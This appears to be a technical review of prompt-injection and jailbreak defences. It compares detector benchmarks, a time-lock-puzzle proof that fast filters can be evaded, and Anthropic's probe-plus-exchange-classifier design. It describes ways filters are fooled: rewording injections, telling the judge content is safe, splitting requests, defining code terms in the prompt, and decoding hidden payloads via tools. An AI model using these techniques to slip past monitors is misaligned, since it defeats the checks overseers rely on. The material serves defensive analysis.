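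In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three small classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and the two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which score from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be an attack. To find out what they react to, Biswas varied an injected instruction in two ways. Its wording was either harmful, as in a scam, or harmless, such as an order to translate the answer. The instruction either stood alone or came at the end of a document such as an email.

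The harmlessly worded instructions are still injections because they override what the user asked for. Some require the model to answer in Base64 or a cipher, but the instructions themselves are in plain text, so there is nothing to decode.

| Detector | Mean score, harmless wording, alone | Mean score, same wording in a document | Injections flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
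| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

The last two columns come from a larger test with 150 such injections and 778 clean documents. Biswas had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, which put all three thresholds below 0.03. The detectors therefore flagged some injections with very low scores, but also many clean documents. ProtectAI-v2 flagged a larger share of the clean documents than of the attacked ones. When Biswas raised the thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1% of the clean documents, the three caught 0.7%, 4.0% and 0% of the injections.

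The added length did not cause ProtectAI-v2's score to fall when instructions were placed in documents. Biswas tested this by surrounding the same instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. The mean score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero in both.

These results limit what decoding can achieve. Suppose a decoder exactly restores a share d of the encoded payloads, and the detector flags a share r of the same payloads in plain text. If the two are independent, the decoded view catches

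d × r

of the attacks. Even a perfect decoder, with d = 1, can only raise recall to r. For the larger Prompt Guard and the injections in the table, that is 30.7%, or 4.0% at the stricter threshold. The raw view may catch a few more because encoded text looks strange, but not because the detector recognises the instruction.

The value of r depends on what surrounds the decoded text. ProtectAI-v2 scored the instructions much higher alone than in a document, so it might detect an encoded instruction more easily than a plain one embedded in a document if the decoder passed on only the recovered fragment. Biswas did not test this. Isolating the fragment would not help Prompt Guard 2, which gave the instructions low scores both alone and in a document.

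A more basic difficulty is that "Translate your answer into French" is legitimate when the user types it and an injection when a stranger puts it in an email, and none of these detectors receives the user's request. The text alone still provides some evidence of an injection. Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, whether each text contained an injection. At a threshold set on ordinary prompts, Qwen missed 80.5% of the harmlessly worded injections, but it scored an attacked document above a clean one 90.9% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have helped Qwen, whereas the three classifiers ranked the documents too poorly for any threshold to help much.

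Qwen could also follow instructions in the text it was judging. On a set of about 210 attacks, adding a sentence that told the judge the content was safe raised its miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same sentence reduced the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate from 55.7% to 4.3%, probably because it contained words typical of attacks. This supports Biswas's explanation that the classifiers react more to vocabulary than to the presence of a planted instruction. When another model reworded 91 injections as ordinary prose, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, though the reworded injections also worked less often.

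When two small Qwen models had no other defence, the injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. The models followed 41% and 43% of all the injections. However, all the documents came from one collection, and the instruction was always at the end. Half of the attacked documents had 19 tokens or fewer, including the instruction, so the figures may not hold for full-length emails.

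### Payloads that take too long to recover

Most decoders run quickly, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied payloads that no fast decoder can recover. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they proved that, for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that takes little work to lock but a set amount of computation to unlock. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and publishes n with a starting number r. The solution is

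r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square the number t times in a row, as far as cryptographers know.

For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then n = 77. With r = 2 and t = 6, a solver squares six times and gets the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The setter knows the primes and can replace the exponent, 2⁶ = 64, with 4, its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Calculating 2⁴ = 16 takes only two squarings. When t is very large and the primes are too large for anyone to work out from n, this shortcut saves the setter nearly all the work.

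The theorem uses the puzzle as follows:

1. Start with a program that writes innocent prompts and uses random numbers to choose each word.
2. Replace those random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful message encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompts look just like the innocent ones.
3. Construct a language model that recovers the random numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and follows it. If it finds no message, it answers the prompt normally.

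A filter could find the hidden message by doing the same work as the model, but it would have to do so for every prompt, because the harmful ones look no different from the rest. These prompts are ordinary prose, with no odd characters or tokens to trigger a decoder, so a program that decodes repeatedly up to a time limit would find no sign that anything remained hidden.

Here, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof does not specify. As a rough example, if ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million. It would not cover a filter that takes a hundredth of the model's time. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying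 to any safety system with fewer computational resources than its model, which is a broader claim than Ball and colleagues proved.

The theorem also concerns a specially constructed model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may seem contrived. In a revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they argue that this does not matter, because a filter that cannot inspect a model's internals ought to work for every model. One such model is enough to rule out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that a particular filter fails to protect a particular model.

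The theorem also does not apply to Base64, homoglyphs or reversed text, which a program can undo in a fraction of a second. A filter that misses an attack in one of these forms has enough time to decode it, but lacks the right decoder or a classifier that recognises the decoded attack.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that alter the prompt before the model receives it, as normalisation does. The extension depends on *watermarks*, hidden patterns that the writer of a text can later detect. If a watermark survives every edit the filter may make, it can carry a hidden message past the filter. No known watermark survives all possible edits, so the result does not cover a filter that may change the text in any way.

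Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found a similar gap between filters and models in four deployed chat systems. They also found that even strong reasoning models could not reliably detect the attacks unless they took 3 to 70 times as long. A check that takes 20 milliseconds would then take between 60 milliseconds and 1.4 seconds. A developer may accept that delay for a few suspicious inputs, but probably not for every message.

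### Instructions that appear after the check

Some payloads become readable only after the model, or a program working with it, processes the input. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) tested a detector that scanned both the original data and the text a program reconstructed from it, but 94.3% of the attacks still succeeded. Checking whether the data made sense did block this particular kind of attack. In *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, Townsend (August 2026) reported on encrypted instructions that became readable only after the models' own tools processed them.

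An agent with tools can create text that did not exist when the detector checked the input. In Graves's tests, models wrote short Python programs to decode invisible characters. The same happens in ordinary work whenever an agent unpacks a compressed file or opens an encrypted document with a key the user supplied. Checking the result when the tool returns it is simpler than trying to predict every such step at the input.

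The model can also decode text in its own reasoning, without a tool. There is then no tool result to check, only the model's internal computations and its response.

### Checking the response together with the prompt

If a model recovers a hidden request and acts on it, the response may reveal the request however the attacker disguised it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a defence that Anthropic built on this principle. The defence is a jailbreak filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its results do not measure prompt injection detection.

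The previous version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, so each had only part of the evidence. Attackers got past the first by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts across a long prompt. They got past the second by having the model answer in terms explained only in the prompt.

These disguises also made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

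Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt first, then checks the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model generates it. The pieces of a split request are often joined in the response, and innocent-looking terms may become suspicious when read with the prompt that defined them.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the two separate ones. To reduce this, the final system works in two stages:

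1. A linear probe, like those in the audit of guard models, computes a score from the protected model's internal vectors at every layer. The model has already computed these vectors, so the probe costs almost nothing.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so that one unusual token does not trigger an alarm.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the exchange.
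4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, z is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The first threshold can be low because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. Of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage and the system refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the exchanges it had checked twice.

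The probe and a classifier worked better together than two classifiers did, because their scores were less alike. Two classifiers that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, but the probe uses different evidence.

Each label used to train the probe applied to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with ordinary text, and a simple training method would train the probe to score that opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score an opening as harmless and raise the score later. Their training method also heavily penalised confident false alarms.

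The theorem about fast filters does not cover this design, because the probe uses the model's internals after the model has done its computation. If the model had solved a puzzle, its vectors might contain the recovered message, though a weighted sum could still miss it. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check the output. Such filters can fail even with more computing time than the model, but only where the harm is very hard to judge from the output.

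### Measured robustness and cost

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the separate classifiers | High-risk attacks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
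| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system used about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Part of this reduction came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from the two-stage design.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table makes it look, because the rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. One success in about 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the separate classifiers. The protected model, the questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between some of the tests.

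Another measure is whether anyone found a *universal* jailbreak, defined here as a single method that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each. Nobody found one against the final system in 1,736 hours of attempts. Experts outside the main test found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. Willison (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, a later model, although it acknowledged a potential narrower one.

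The refusal rate of one in 2,000 comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some refusals may have been correct, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%. A rate that low would probably be harder to achieve with a prompt injection detector, because documents often contain instructions to somebody, whereas few ordinary conversations resemble requests for weapons.

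### Changes needed for prompt injection

A filter for weapons information can look for content that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, but an injection may request something harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one of them tells the reader to forward an invoice to an outside address. Forwarding an invoice is a normal office task, so the sign of an attack is that the user asked only for a summary.

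To detect this, a classifier needs the user's request, the outside text labelled with its source, and the agent's proposed action. Such a check could catch the harmlessly worded injections in Biswas's tests without recognising their wording, as long as they lead to an action the user didn't request. An injection that only slants the summary would be harder to catch, because the agent would still appear to be doing what the user asked.

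The check also has to finish before the agent acts, because a filter can cut off a harmful answer halfway through but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

Instructions that appear during the work call for repeated checks:

1. Treat every tool result as a new input, including the output of programs that the agent wrote itself.
2. Create and check its views before the text enters the model's context.
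3. If a tool decodes or unpacks text from an untrusted source, keep the label "untrusted" on the result.
4. Compare each proposed action with the user's request before running it.

Suppose the agent decodes a Base64 attachment. The scan before decoding may have found only a string of letters and digits, but the second scan receives the decoded sentence. The detector must still recognise that sentence as an injection, so its recall on plain text limits the second scan too.

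False alarms accumulate over these scans, as they do over views and chunks. A second stage could clear many of them, but only if the first stage also escalates the real attacks. The three classifiers that Biswas tested would be a poor first stage. The attacks they missed had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007, so a rule that escalated borderline scores would let nearly all of them through. The probe would also need new training data, because its labels concern weapons rather than whose instructions the model is following.

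Anthropic uses a similar design in the auto mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. A probe scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the agent's context. If it finds a likely injection, it passes the text on with a warning. A separate classifier checks each action before it runs. Because the probe scans command output, it can examine text that a command has just decoded.

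Anthropic commissioned an outside test of 72 indirect injection scenarios in July 2026. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If repeated attempts at a scenario usually have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and the true success rate on similar attacks could be as high as 4%. Attackers can also try scenarios outside the test. In August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time.
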